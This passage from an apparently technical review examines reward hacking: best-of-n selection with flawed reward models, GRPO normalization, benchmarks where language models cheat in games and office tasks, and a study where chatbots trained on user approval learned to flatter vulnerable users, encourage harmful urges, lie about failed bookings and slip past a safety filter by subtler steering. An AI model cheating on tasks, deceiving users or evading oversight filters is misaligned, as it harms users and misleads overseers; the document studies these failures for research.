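Gui and colleagues first tested their theory on simulated answers, with six levels of correlation between score and quality and n up to 512. When quality was uniformly distributed, the quality of the selected answer never declined as n grew if the errors were normal or Laplace. It did decline, at all six correlations, when the errors were t-distributed with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, where fewer degrees mean a heavier tail. A higher correlation delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, quality peaked at n = 12 for a correlation of 0.5 and at n = 32 for a correlation of 0.95.

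Another set of simulations used normally distributed errors that were largest for the worst answers. Quality declined within the tested range at four of the six correlations, and in the worst case it ended lower than under random selection. In one of those four cases, the simulated reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so good accuracy on pairs did not rule out a decline.

In a test with real reward models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 competition maths problems in MATH-500 and each of 1,319 easier problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored the answers with and without the question. When scoring with the question, none produced a statistically clear decline on either set.

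One reward model, Tulu-3 8B, failed on MATH-500 when it scored answers without the question. Accuracy peaked at $n = 4$ and had fallen by 0.060 at $n = 256$ (95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.088). The top-scoring 1% of answers were right 3.1 percentage points less often than answers in general, compared with 5.4 points more often when the model scored them with the question.

The missing question is probably not the whole explanation. The answer-only condition also presented the answer as if it were the user's message. When the researchers kept the normal layout and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", the decline was 0.008 and could easily have been chance. Attaching the wrong questions made the reward model much worse at ranking pairs, but did not produce a clear decline either. The unfamiliar input format may have caused much of the decline in the answer-only condition, which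 makes that result a poor guide to ordinary use.

The failures on public data are harder to dismiss. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) released a benchmark with 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models, on maths, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and coding. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on these five tasks. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were at least as accurate as the average. In the other six, all on a set of Python programming problems called MBPP+, they were less accurate.

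With Eurus-7B, one of the six, accuracy on MBPP+ peaked at $n = 2$ and was 0.059 lower at $n = 32$. With three others, it was highest at $n = 1$.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Loss of accuracy, $n = 1$ to $n = 32$ |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 0.171 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 0.165 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 0.076 |

This is harm on average, because a developer would have done better to return a random program. It is also a crude failure, since all three reward models ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly. The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid Python, define the required function and include a description of it. These associations do not establish what the reward models were responding to. The answers came from language models released in 2024, so the proportion of failures may be quite different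 for current systems.

Even these averages hide large differences. Among programs written by Llama 3 8B, the eighth that Eurus-7B scored highest were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average, but among programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the top eighth were correct 12.7 points less often. For each of the other five failing reward models, the direction of the effect also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The pattern resembles the invented mixture, except that the groups are language models rather than prompts.

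### Capping n

Gui and colleagues turned this analysis into a rule for limiting n. They split the prompts for each task in half. On one half, they checked whether the four highest-scoring of the 32 answers were right less often than the average answer. If so, they chose the n between 1 and 32 that gave the best accuracy on that half. Otherwise, they left n at 32. They then measured accuracy with that n on the other half, and repeated the procedure with the halves swapped.

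The cap raised accuracy by 0.092 on average in the six failing combinations and by 0.0085 over all 65. *Soft best-of-n*, which picks randomly among the sampled answers while favoring higher-scoring ones, did about as well, with gains of 0.092 and 0.007. Its strength also has to be tuned. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried it on models that control robots, with 75 candidates in each of 60 cases, and found only a modest improvement. No single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations.

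The accuracy of the top four answers predicted where a cap would help, with an AUROC of 0.98, but ordinary pairwise accuracy did nearly as well, at 0.97. A developer with a reliable measure of pairwise accuracy on the task might therefore learn little more from checking the top four answers.

The rule also needs labelled outcomes, so someone must know which answers are right. This is feasible for maths problems and programs with tests, but much harder for advice or essays. A cap chosen at $n = 32$ also does not guarantee good results at larger values. If the reward model is wrong only about the top 0.1% of answers, the error affects 3% of selections at $n = 32$ and 63% at $n = 1{,}000$.

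Some methods use the scores instead of labels. Yano and colleagues fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores of the answers sampled so far, and assume that the one with the higher mean represents the right answers. If the other is wider, they estimate $n^\star$ and stop once they have sampled that many answers, though never before 32. This improved accuracy and used fewer samples on datasets where accuracy would otherwise have fallen. But on prompts where wrong answers score higher on average, which selection harms from the start, the method treats the wrong answers as the right ones. Yano and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need further work.

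*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the selection rule to each prompt. It estimates how heavy a prompt's upper tail is from its highest scores, and selects more cautiously when the tail is heavy. Across 500 prompts, the estimates ranged from light to heavy, which is a good argument against using one rule for all. On average, the method avoided the decline of ordinary best-of-n and gained more than a uniformly cautious rule. However, Hsu and colleagues measure the tail of the scores, not of the errors, and many very high scores could mean many excellent answers. In the public data, Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores predicted poorly where a cap would help (AUROC 0.36), although they could not test *Best-of-Tails* itself.

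### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, earlier treated the problem as a version of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder for an item at auction has often overestimated its value. They call the point where over-optimization begins the "hacking threshold".

Because n must be a whole number, it is a coarse control, especially at small values. Khalaf and colleagues propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which makes the number of samples random:

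1. Choose a number $\mu > 0$.
2. Draw a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$ and add 1, to be sure of at least one answer.
3. Sample that many answers and return the one with the highest score.

Best-of-Poisson draws $\mu + 1$ samples on average, and the developer can adjust $\mu$ as finely as needed. The winner's position $u$ in the ranking has density $(1 + \mu u)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$. Khalaf and colleagues show that this is very close to the distribution that best trades off reward against distance from the original model. For a given average score, its Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most 0.007 above the minimum. Best-of-Poisson therefore approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty, without any training.

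Best-of-Poisson does not make the selected answers safer. In the invented mixture, using it with an average of 16 samples leaves the minority of prompts at 0.06, the same as ordinary best-of-16.

The protection is supposed to come from *HedgeTune*, an algorithm for choosing n, $\mu$ or the strength of soft best-of-n. For ordinary best-of-n it works as follows:

1. Collect a set of answers with both a reward-model score and a trusted measure of quality, such as the verdict of a stronger but more expensive model.
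2. Replace each score with its position $u$ in the ranking.
3. Estimate how fast expected quality changes with n, using the derivative of the formula above:
$$V'(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$
4. Find the n at which this is zero, and round it to a whole number.

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with a true reward proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, which is highest around the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. Expected quality is then proportional to $n/\big((n+12)(n+13)\big)$, which peaks at $n = \sqrt{156} \approx 12.5$. If the best possible quality is 1, a random answer averages 0.19, an answer selected from 12 or 13 averages 0.68, and one selected from 80 averages 0.32.

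The method relies on a theorem that expected true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, whatever the true reward looks like. As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose that answers are good between the 50th and 90th percentiles, bad between the 90th and 99.9th, and good again above that, while everything in the bottom half is bad. Then

$$V(n) = 0.9^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.999^n,$$

which rises from 0.40 at $n = 1$ to 0.61 at $n = 3$, falls to 0.05 around $n = 45$, and climbs above 0.99 by $n = 5{,}000$. An algorithm that looks for a zero slope could settle on 45, the worst choice of all. The single turning point is guaranteed only if $Q$ itself turns at most once, as in Gui and colleagues' version. They also point out that averaging over easy prompts that peak early and hard prompts that peak late can create several turns, even if each prompt has only one.

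Khalaf and colleagues tested their methods in two settings. In one, they generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the scores of the best ones. True reward rose and then fell as $n$ grew, and HedgeTune found the peak. With only the top 5% of summaries reversed, a well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once $n$ reached around 50.

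The more realistic experiment used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. A large reward model's scores served as the true reward, and much smaller reward models were trained on its preferences, in some cases with a quarter of the choices wrong. As selection got harder, true reward sometimes rose and then fell, sometimes fell from the start, and sometimes fell or stayed flat before rising. Where it rose and then fell, a suitable n, $\mu$ or soft setting kept the average near its peak.

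That setting is the same for all prompts. In the invented mixture, the averaged curve never turns down, so the procedure would set n as high as possible. Tuning n separately for each prompt would protect the minority, but the developer would need to know how good a set of answers to each prompt is, and could then usually just return a good one.

### Harm to single prompts

A falling average shows that selection has made results worse on some prompts. The chance of a right answer to any one problem can fall by at most 1, so when accuracy on the 500 maths problems fell by 0.060 between $n = 4$ and $n = 256$, the chance must have fallen on at least 6% of them. The true share could be much larger, because gains on other problems may have offset many of the losses. A rising average gives no such minimum, since it can occur with no losses at all or, as in the mixture, with heavy losses on a fifth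 of prompts.

Average results can also hide harm to individual prompts when researchers evaluate other methods for preventing reward hacking. For example, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers the reward model is uncertain about, and reports that average accuracy on GSM8K then keeps improving as n increases. The method could still do worse on some problems than picking an answer at random.

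*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) comes closer to counting individual failures. On 1,000 prompts based on film reviews, average true reward rose with $n$, but the number of unacceptable answers that the reward model rated as good also rose, from 104 at $n = 1$ to 210 at $n = 32$. This increase does not prove that selection gave those prompts worse answers. Selection raises the score of whatever answer it returns, so an answer that was unacceptable and rated bad at $n = 1$ may be replaced by one that is equally unacceptable but rated good.

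Nobody seems to have published a direct count of how many prompts get worse answers as n grows, or a test of whether the same prompts get worse answers when the experiment is repeated. Khalaf and colleagues traced the curve for a single prompt, but they had designed its scores to produce the failure. For real reward models, Khalaf, Gui, Yano and their colleagues mostly report averages over whole sets of prompts.

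The data for a direct count already exist. Yano and colleagues' 10,000 answers per problem put 100 in the top 1%, so the standard error of their accuracy is at most 5 percentage points. Thirty-two answers per prompt are too few, because the top eighth contains only four answers and the standard error can be as large as 25 points. The larger sample would be enough to identify, from half the answers, problems on which the answers a reward model scores highest are much worse than random ones, and to check the finding on the other half.

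## Equal reward targets for unequal prompts

Best-of-n gives every prompt the same number of samples and lets the final score vary, whereas a doctor who treats to a target adjusts the dose to reach a fixed value. The closest AI counterpart to treating to a target would be to require the same reward for every prompt, including prompts for which no good answer scores that high. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers of image generators already do this, and that it causes reward hacking on some prompts.

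### One bound for every image prompt

An image generator turns a text prompt into a picture. Developers often train one to minimize a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x),$$

where $R_k(x)$ is the score that the $k$th reward model gives image $x$, $w_k$ is that model's weight, and $C$ is a constant. Ba and colleagues treat $C$ as an upper bound on total reward that is the same for every prompt. They generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest score differed from prompt to prompt. If the acceptable images for some prompt cannot score as high as $C$, they reason, training will push past the best of them, and the score can then rise only at the expense of the picture.

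Under their formal definition, an image is hacked if at least one of its scores is higher than any acceptable image for that prompt can get, but people would judge it lower in quality than every acceptable image. They conclude that a single bound "inevitably" produces hacked images on some prompts.

The argument does not establish this, because $C$ has no effect on training. The gradient of the loss is $-\sum_k w_k \nabla R_k(x)$, which does not contain $C$, so setting $C$ to 1 or to 1,000 gives the same model. Training therefore pushes the reward up on every prompt without limit instead of toward a target, and the result depends on which images the reward models overrate. Training could not produce hacked images if the highest scores always went to acceptable ones, however much the maximum scores differed between prompts. But if the reward models overrated bad images on every prompt, training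 could hack every prompt even with identical maximum scores.

Another step fails when there are several reward models. Suppose two equally weighted reward models score a prompt's two acceptable images (1, 0) and (0, 1). An image that scores (0.9, 0.9) has a total of 1.8, which exceeds the best acceptable total of 1. But neither of its scores exceeds 1, the best acceptable score on each reward model, so it does not count as hacked. Ba and colleagues also assert, without deriving it, that quality falls once the total passes the acceptable maximum.

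The squared distance $(C - R)^2$ is a loss that does set a target, $C$, for the reward $R$. Training on it pushes $R$ up in proportion to $C - R$. With a target of 1.0, a prompt at 0.5 gets five times the push of a prompt at 0.9, and a prompt that can't honestly reach the target keeps getting pushed. This would be a true counterpart of escalating treatment in patients who don't respond, but Ba and colleagues criticize a different loss.

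The paper's experiments are more informative than its proof. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo, an image generator, with four reward models. The weakest, CLIP, predicted human preferences correctly about 60% of the time, and the two strongest about 88%. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score rose by 7.3%, while the scores from two reward models trained on human preferences fell by 2.8% and 4.4%.

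The method they propose works as follows:

1. Generate 50 images for each prompt and keep those on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning that no other image does at least as well on every reward and better on one.
2. Train the generator to move its images for that prompt toward this frontier, using optimal transport, a technique for matching one set of points to another at the lowest total cost.
3. Every 100 steps, have GPT-4o inspect sample images for signs of hacking. If it finds any, drop the reward model responsible and return to an earlier checkpoint.
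4. Once the remaining reward models are stable, replace the stored frontier with the best images generated during training.

Ba and colleagues counted the images that improved on the original generator's on all four rewards, and those that were worse on all four.

| Training | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Single bound, best choice of weights | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Prompt-specific bounds, weighted sum | 13.7% | 3.5% |
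| Prompt-specific bounds, squared distance | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| Stored frontier with optimal transport | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Same, dropping weak reward models | 14.9% | 4.3% |
| Full method | 17.1% | 2.4% |

Replacing the single bound with prompt-specific ones did not clearly help. The share of images that improved on every reward stayed about the same or fell, and more images got worse on every reward. Dropping the weak reward models made the largest difference, doubling the share that improved on every reward. The full method seems to produce better images, since human judges preferred them to those from single-bound training in about 80% of comparisons. But the results suggest that weak reward models were at least as much of a problem as unequal prompts.

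Ba and colleagues do not report whether the images that collapsed came from prompts with low maximum scores, which would be the most direct test. Their estimates of those maximums are also rough. A new image from the same generator has about a 1 in 51 chance of scoring higher than the best of the first 50, and such an image may be good.

### A stopping threshold for each prompt

A fixed reward level acts as a target if a developer keeps sampling answers until one reaches it. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 2 on one prompt and 0 on another. With a threshold of 3, the first prompt needs about 6 samples on average and the second about 740. The first user's answer comes from the top 16% of the reward model's ranking for that prompt, and the second user's from the top 0.13%. If the reward model makes its worst mistakes on the answers it ranks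 very highest for each prompt, the second user is far more exposed to them.

The second prompt need not even be harder, since Bradley–Terry scores can differ by a constant between prompts whose answers are equally good.

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, reject a fixed threshold for a similar reason. They found that the median reward varied widely across 100 prompts, even with the same language model. Their concern is wasted computation, not harm. They treat sampling as a version of Pandora's box, a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. Each box holds an unknown prize $v$ and costs $c$ to open, and the player may keep the best prize found. When the boxes are identical, the best strategy is to stop once a prize reaches the value $\tau$ for which

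$$E[\max(v - \tau,\, 0)] = c,$$

because the expected improvement from another box is then no more than its cost.

Weitzman's rule assumes that the player knows how the prizes are distributed. Kalayci and colleagues estimate this distribution separately for each prompt while sampling:

1. Sample a minimum number of answers and score them.
2. Exponentiate the scores, fit an exponential distribution to those above the median, and use it to estimate the prompt's 99th-percentile score, $\kappa$.
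3. Convert each score $v$ into an "acceptance rate", $\min\{2e^v/(e^v + e^\kappa),\, 1\}$. An answer at the 99th percentile or above gets 1, an answer one point below it gets 0.54, and an answer two points below gets 0.24.
4. Stop if the best answer's acceptance rate has reached the estimated $\tau$ for this prompt. Otherwise, sample another answer and update the estimates.

In another version, the developer chooses the acceptance rate directly. With a target of 0.9, sampling stops at the first answer that scores within about 0.2 points of the prompt's own 99th percentile.

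The researchers tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. At acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, it matched the results of ordinary best-of-n with 15 to 35% fewer samples. They measured those results with the reward model's own scores, so the experiment is not evidence that the answers were better or safer.

A percentile threshold removes the inequality in the example above. Reaching the 99th percentile takes 100 samples on average, whatever the mean score, so the two prompts get about the same optimization pressure. This is closer to giving every patient the same dose than to adjusting each patient's dose until a measurement reaches the same value. The threshold doesn't help when the reward model ranks a prompt's answers backwards.

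### Dividing by a prompt's own spread

The reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO does not require a common reward level either, because it subtracts the prompt's mean reward from each answer's reward. It then divides by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards, which also removes information about how widely they were spread.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Training signals |
|---|---|---|---|
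| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.118 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 2.485, 2.495, 2.505, 2.515 | 2.5 | 0.01118 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The signals are identical, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that some implementations add to the denominator. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the first prompt's best answer to its worst 95% of the time. For the second prompt the figure is 50.7%, so the reward model barely distinguishes the two answers. GRPO still trains the language model to favor the top answer equally strongly in both cases, because it magnifies differences 100 times more on the second prompt than on the first. The second prompt is fairly similar to a non-responder, because its score hardly changes whichever answer the model gives, and the algorithm amplifies the signal as a result.

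Whether this does harm depends on whether the small differences in reward reflect quality or noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models each reward as true quality plus random noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If true quality on a prompt has a standard deviation of 1, noise makes up about 1% of the variance in rewards. If it has a standard deviation of 0.01, noise makes up about 99%. After the division, the second prompt's signals are as large as the first's, even though they are almost entirely noise.

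Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight answers to each and an ordinary reward model. Removing the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative writing prompts from another benchmark, ArenaHard, it rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. They repeated the comparison with two kinds of training that also rewarded variety. The AlpacaEval win rate rose in both, by 5.3 and 3.5 points, while the ArenaHard win rate rose by 6.6 points in one and fell by 0.9 in the other, well within its margin of error. On maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference. GPT-4o judged the answers on both benchmarks. The results are averages, so they can't be used to tell whether the prompts with the smallest spread gained the most.

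### Overconfident forecasts

The division can also distort training when the rewards contain no error. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search the news and estimate the probabilities of future events. They used a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the highest average reward to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. One such rule is based on the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome.

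GRPO compares several forecasts of the same event, and how much their scores differ depends on whether the event happens. If the forecasts cluster around 70%, small differences between them change the Brier score less than half as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which removes this difference in scale, so the training signal gives too much weight to cases where the more likely outcome occurred.

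Ye and colleagues prove that, with many forecasts per event, the model is no longer aiming at the true probability $q_k$ of outcome $k$ but at

$$\tilde q_k \propto \frac{q_k}{\sigma_k + \epsilon},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the scores if outcome $k$ occurs and $\epsilon$ is the small constant in the denominator. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, with forecasts close to $p$ and a negligible $\epsilon$, this works out as

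$$\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the true probability is 70% and the model already forecasts 70%, the training signal pulls it toward 84%. As the forecast rises, the target rises further, and the forecast moves toward 100%.

Experiments support this. Ye and colleagues trained the model with and without the division, once with the Brier score as the reward and once with a logarithmic score. With either reward, the division made the forecasts progressively worse on both scores. It made the model too confident in its top choice but had no significant effect on how often that choice was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

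### The case for keeping the division

With right-or-wrong rewards, a small spread can indicate a rare success worth learning from. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.33, and dividing by that raises the correct answer's signal from 0.875 to 2.65. If it solves another problem in four of eight attempts, each correct answer's signal rises only from 0.5 to 1.

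Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, explain why dividing by the standard deviation can speed up learning. For a simplified model in which each problem has one correct answer, they prove that the variance of a problem's rewards limits the curvature of its objective, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as training adjusts the parameters. Training can safely take larger steps where curvature is low, and dividing by the standard deviation automatically enlarges the steps when a problem's rewards vary little.

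They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model on GSM8K with and without the division. The two versions performed the same for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, the version with the division led by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, and a smaller lead remained at iteration 500. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the division again helped on a harder training set. But when the model could already solve most of the training problems, three repetitions showed no clear difference.

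The gain was larger on hard problems, contrary to what the comparison with non-responders would suggest. The division gave these problems extra weight, and they benefited, probably because the reward was a check of the final answer, so even a small spread in rewards contained real information. In Li and colleagues' chat experiments, much of a small spread was probably noise. A developer can therefore reasonably keep the division for checkable problems and drop it for learned reward models. Ye and colleagues' forecasting results are an exception, because the reward was exact but the events were uncertain.

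In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) suggest leaving prompts whose rewards have little spread out of training. They found that as the spread shrank, the part of the update that comes from rewards shrank too, while the part from general penalties, such as the penalty for drifting from the starting model, stayed the same. Low-spread prompts therefore mostly train the model in ways that have nothing to do with the prompt. In each iteration, they ranked prompts by the variance of their rewards and kept the top ones that together made up most of the total variance. This raised GRPO's average success rate over four tasks from 67.5% to 71.2%, but lowered the rate by 3 points on one of them, the navigation game FrozenLake.

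The same experiments provide only limited evidence for the division. Dr. GRPO, a variant without it, averaged only 55.8%, but nearly all of the gap comes from FrozenLake, where it scored 23.2% against GRPO's 70.9%. On the other three tasks, the two scored within a percentage point of each other. Dr. GRPO also handles answer length differently, so the gap may not be due to the division alone.

If the model fails a problem on every attempt, the rewards are all the same, so filtering removes the problem and training doesn't directly improve the model on it. In the terms used for patients, this is closer to withholding treatment from non-responders than to overdosing them.

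### Reward hacking on harder tasks

The evidence so far concerns how developers set rewards, but two benchmarks published in 2026 tested whether finished models cheat more when a task is harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) put language models in text-based games that contained deliberate opportunities to cheat, and used a program to detect whether a model took them. It also varied the difficulty of three games over five levels, by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks in Tower of Hanoi and shuffling the 15-puzzle more.

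The tests covered five models: GPT-5-Codex, Kimi K2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For most models and games, the share of runs with cheating rose steadily with difficulty. Each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs, so any single rate could easily be off by 15 percentage points, but the repeated pattern is less likely to be due to chance. Longer games might also give a model more time to find a way to cheat. That could explain the rise in Tower of Hanoi, but it fits Wordle less well, because the harder versions allowed fewer guesses.

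Telling the models that more was at stake affected cheating much less than making the games harder. The models cheated at nearly the same rate whether they were told only to win or told that they would be replaced if they lost. Claude and Gemini cheated slightly less under the threat.

Roth and colleagues also tested 12 models on a wider set of 21 games. The table gives results for the five models above and three others. The honest win rate is the share of games without cheating that the model won.

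| Model | Runs with cheating | Honest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.0% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 58.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 22.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.3% | 52.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 28.5% | 50.7% |

Gemma won least often by honest play but had one of the lowest rates of cheating, so difficulty alone does not determine how often a model cheats. The link between difficulty and cheating seems to hold better within a model than between models, perhaps because weaker models are also worse at finding ways to cheat, or because developers train their models differently.

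*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on office-like tasks such as processing data and searching logs. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but much less reinforcement learning, cheated 0.6% of the time. This suggests optimization pressure during training matters, although the two models' later training differed in other ways.

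Thaman also found that models cheated more on harder work. In chains of five tasks, the average rate was 2.3% when the tasks were small and simple and 8.1% when they were complex. Models that hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. A rate near zero on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence of how often a model will cheat on difficult ones, especially as each model attempted only 40 single tasks and 35 chains.

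### Are hard tasks like non-responders?

Honest effort does little to raise the score on hard tasks, just as the drug does little for non-responders. But in the dose example, non-responders were harmed because the doctor gave them more of the drug, while in these benchmarks nobody raised the pressure on the hard tasks. The same finished model attempted easy and hard versions under the same instructions, and cheated more on the hard ones.

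In ACCORD, the patients to worry about were those whose blood sugar stayed high despite treatment, so their doctors could see that they had missed the target. A model that cheats successfully, however, reaches the target, and its score looks like that of a model that solved the task.

A model can cheat more often on hard tasks than on easy ones and still lose fewer real solutions there. Suppose it can solve 90% of easy tasks honestly and cheats on 5% of them, while it can solve 10% of hard tasks and cheats on 30%. If it would have solved the tasks it cheats on at the same rates, cheating loses 4.5 real solutions per hundred easy tasks and 3 per hundred hard ones. The greater danger on hard tasks is that a user believes a false success and acts on it, when an honest failure would have been obvious.

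A sampling experiment could test the comparison. A researcher would run problems whose answers a program can check under two rules that use the same total number of samples. One rule would sample each problem until an answer reaches a fixed reward, up to some limit, and the other would give every problem the same number of samples. If hard problems behave like non-responders, the fixed target should produce fewer correct answers on them than equal sampling does, and the loss should grow with the number of extra samples. If the reward model instead scores answers to hard problems badly regardless of how many samples are drawn, results on those problems should be poor under both rules.

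A researcher could separate the effect of optimization pressure from that of difficulty by subtracting 2 points from every score on a problem and sampling to the same fixed target again. The ranking of the answers and the difficulty of the problem would stay the same, but reaching the target would take many more samples. Yano and colleagues' 10,000 scored answers to each problem would probably be enough to run this test without generating more.

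Testing the cheating in games and office tasks would take more work, because training on one task changes the model's behavior on all the others. A researcher would need to train separate copies of a model, some equally on every task and others longer on each task where they had not yet reached a set reward. The researcher would then give both groups the same new tasks and compare their rates of cheating and of real success at each level of difficulty.

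## Training models on each user's approval

A program can check whether a model solved a maths problem or cheated at Wordle, but not whether a conversation about quitting smoking left someone better off. Developers who optimize for users therefore rely on signs of approval, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or the user's decision to keep talking. For most people, approval may be a reasonable proxy for benefit, because they tend to reward answers that help them.

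A user's approval is a poor proxy for their welfare if they reward a chatbot for saying that one more cigarette won't matter. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, call users "gameable" if harmful answers can win their approval. Such users may enjoy agreement, feel the damage only later, or be unable to see what the chatbot did.

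In an invented example, 2% of users are gameable, and a model can either answer honestly or flatter. Honest answers please 80% of ordinary users and 30% of gameable ones, while flattery pleases 40% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable ones.

| Policy | Ordinary users who approve | Gameable users who approve | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Flatters everyone | 40% | 90% | 41.0% |
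| Flatters only gameable users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Training for average approval favors the last policy. The developer sees average approval rise by 1.2 percentage points, and 98% of users get the same answers as before. Gameable users are the opposite of non-responders because their approval is too easy to raise, and they look to the developer like the model's greatest successes.

### The experiment with 2% of users

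Williams and colleagues tested whether training would find this policy unaided. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to simulate its users. The procedure was as follows:

1. Start conversations from a pool of about 128,000 openings written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
2. Have the simulated user rate the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10.
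3. Treat the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Train the chatbot on both groups with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need paired comparisons.
5. Repeat with the updated chatbot until the ratings stop rising.

They used four settings, and at first made every user gameable.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
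|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as theft or heavy drinking | To encourage the urge |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | To lie that the booking succeeded, or discourage it |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Hints at an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

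The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then mixed gameable users with users who rewarded good advice. A short profile available to the chatbot described each gameable user as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and each of the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

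The way the procedure picks examples may have contributed. If all the examples from the gameable 2% of users were rated in the top sixteenth, they would make up 32% of the positive examples.

A profile that calls someone gullible is an unusually clear cue, so the researchers also tried weaker ones. In one version, the only cue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target gameable users even faster. In another, the profiles and opening messages were identical, so the chatbot had to infer the type of user from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. But half of the users were gameable in these versions, so the results do not show that a chatbot could pick out a rare minority from faint cues.

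The invented example shows why rarity matters. Flattery raises a gameable user's approval by 60 points and lowers an ordinary user's by 40. If $q$ is the chance that a particular user is gameable, flattery pays when

$$0.6\,q > 0.4\,(1-q), \qquad \text{or } q > 0.4.$$

Without any cue, $q$ is 2% and training favors honesty. Suppose that 90% of gameable users and 1% of ordinary users say they trust the chatbot completely. Among users who say this, $q$ is 65%, so training favors flattering them. If 5% of ordinary users say it, $q$ is 27% and training favors honesty. The minority's safety therefore depends partly on how little the model can tell about each user.

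### Mitigations and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples.

They also had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of the veto, including one with a written set of principles and one that used vetoed answers as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting. In conversations about therapy and politics, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful ones, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline ones that passed.

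When the chatbot helped users with bookings, the veto made its behavior harder to detect. It stopped lying about successful bookings, which users would soon have discovered, and began steering people away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. GPT-4o-mini often missed this, even though the researchers had shown it the failed booking and told it that hiding errors was deceptive.

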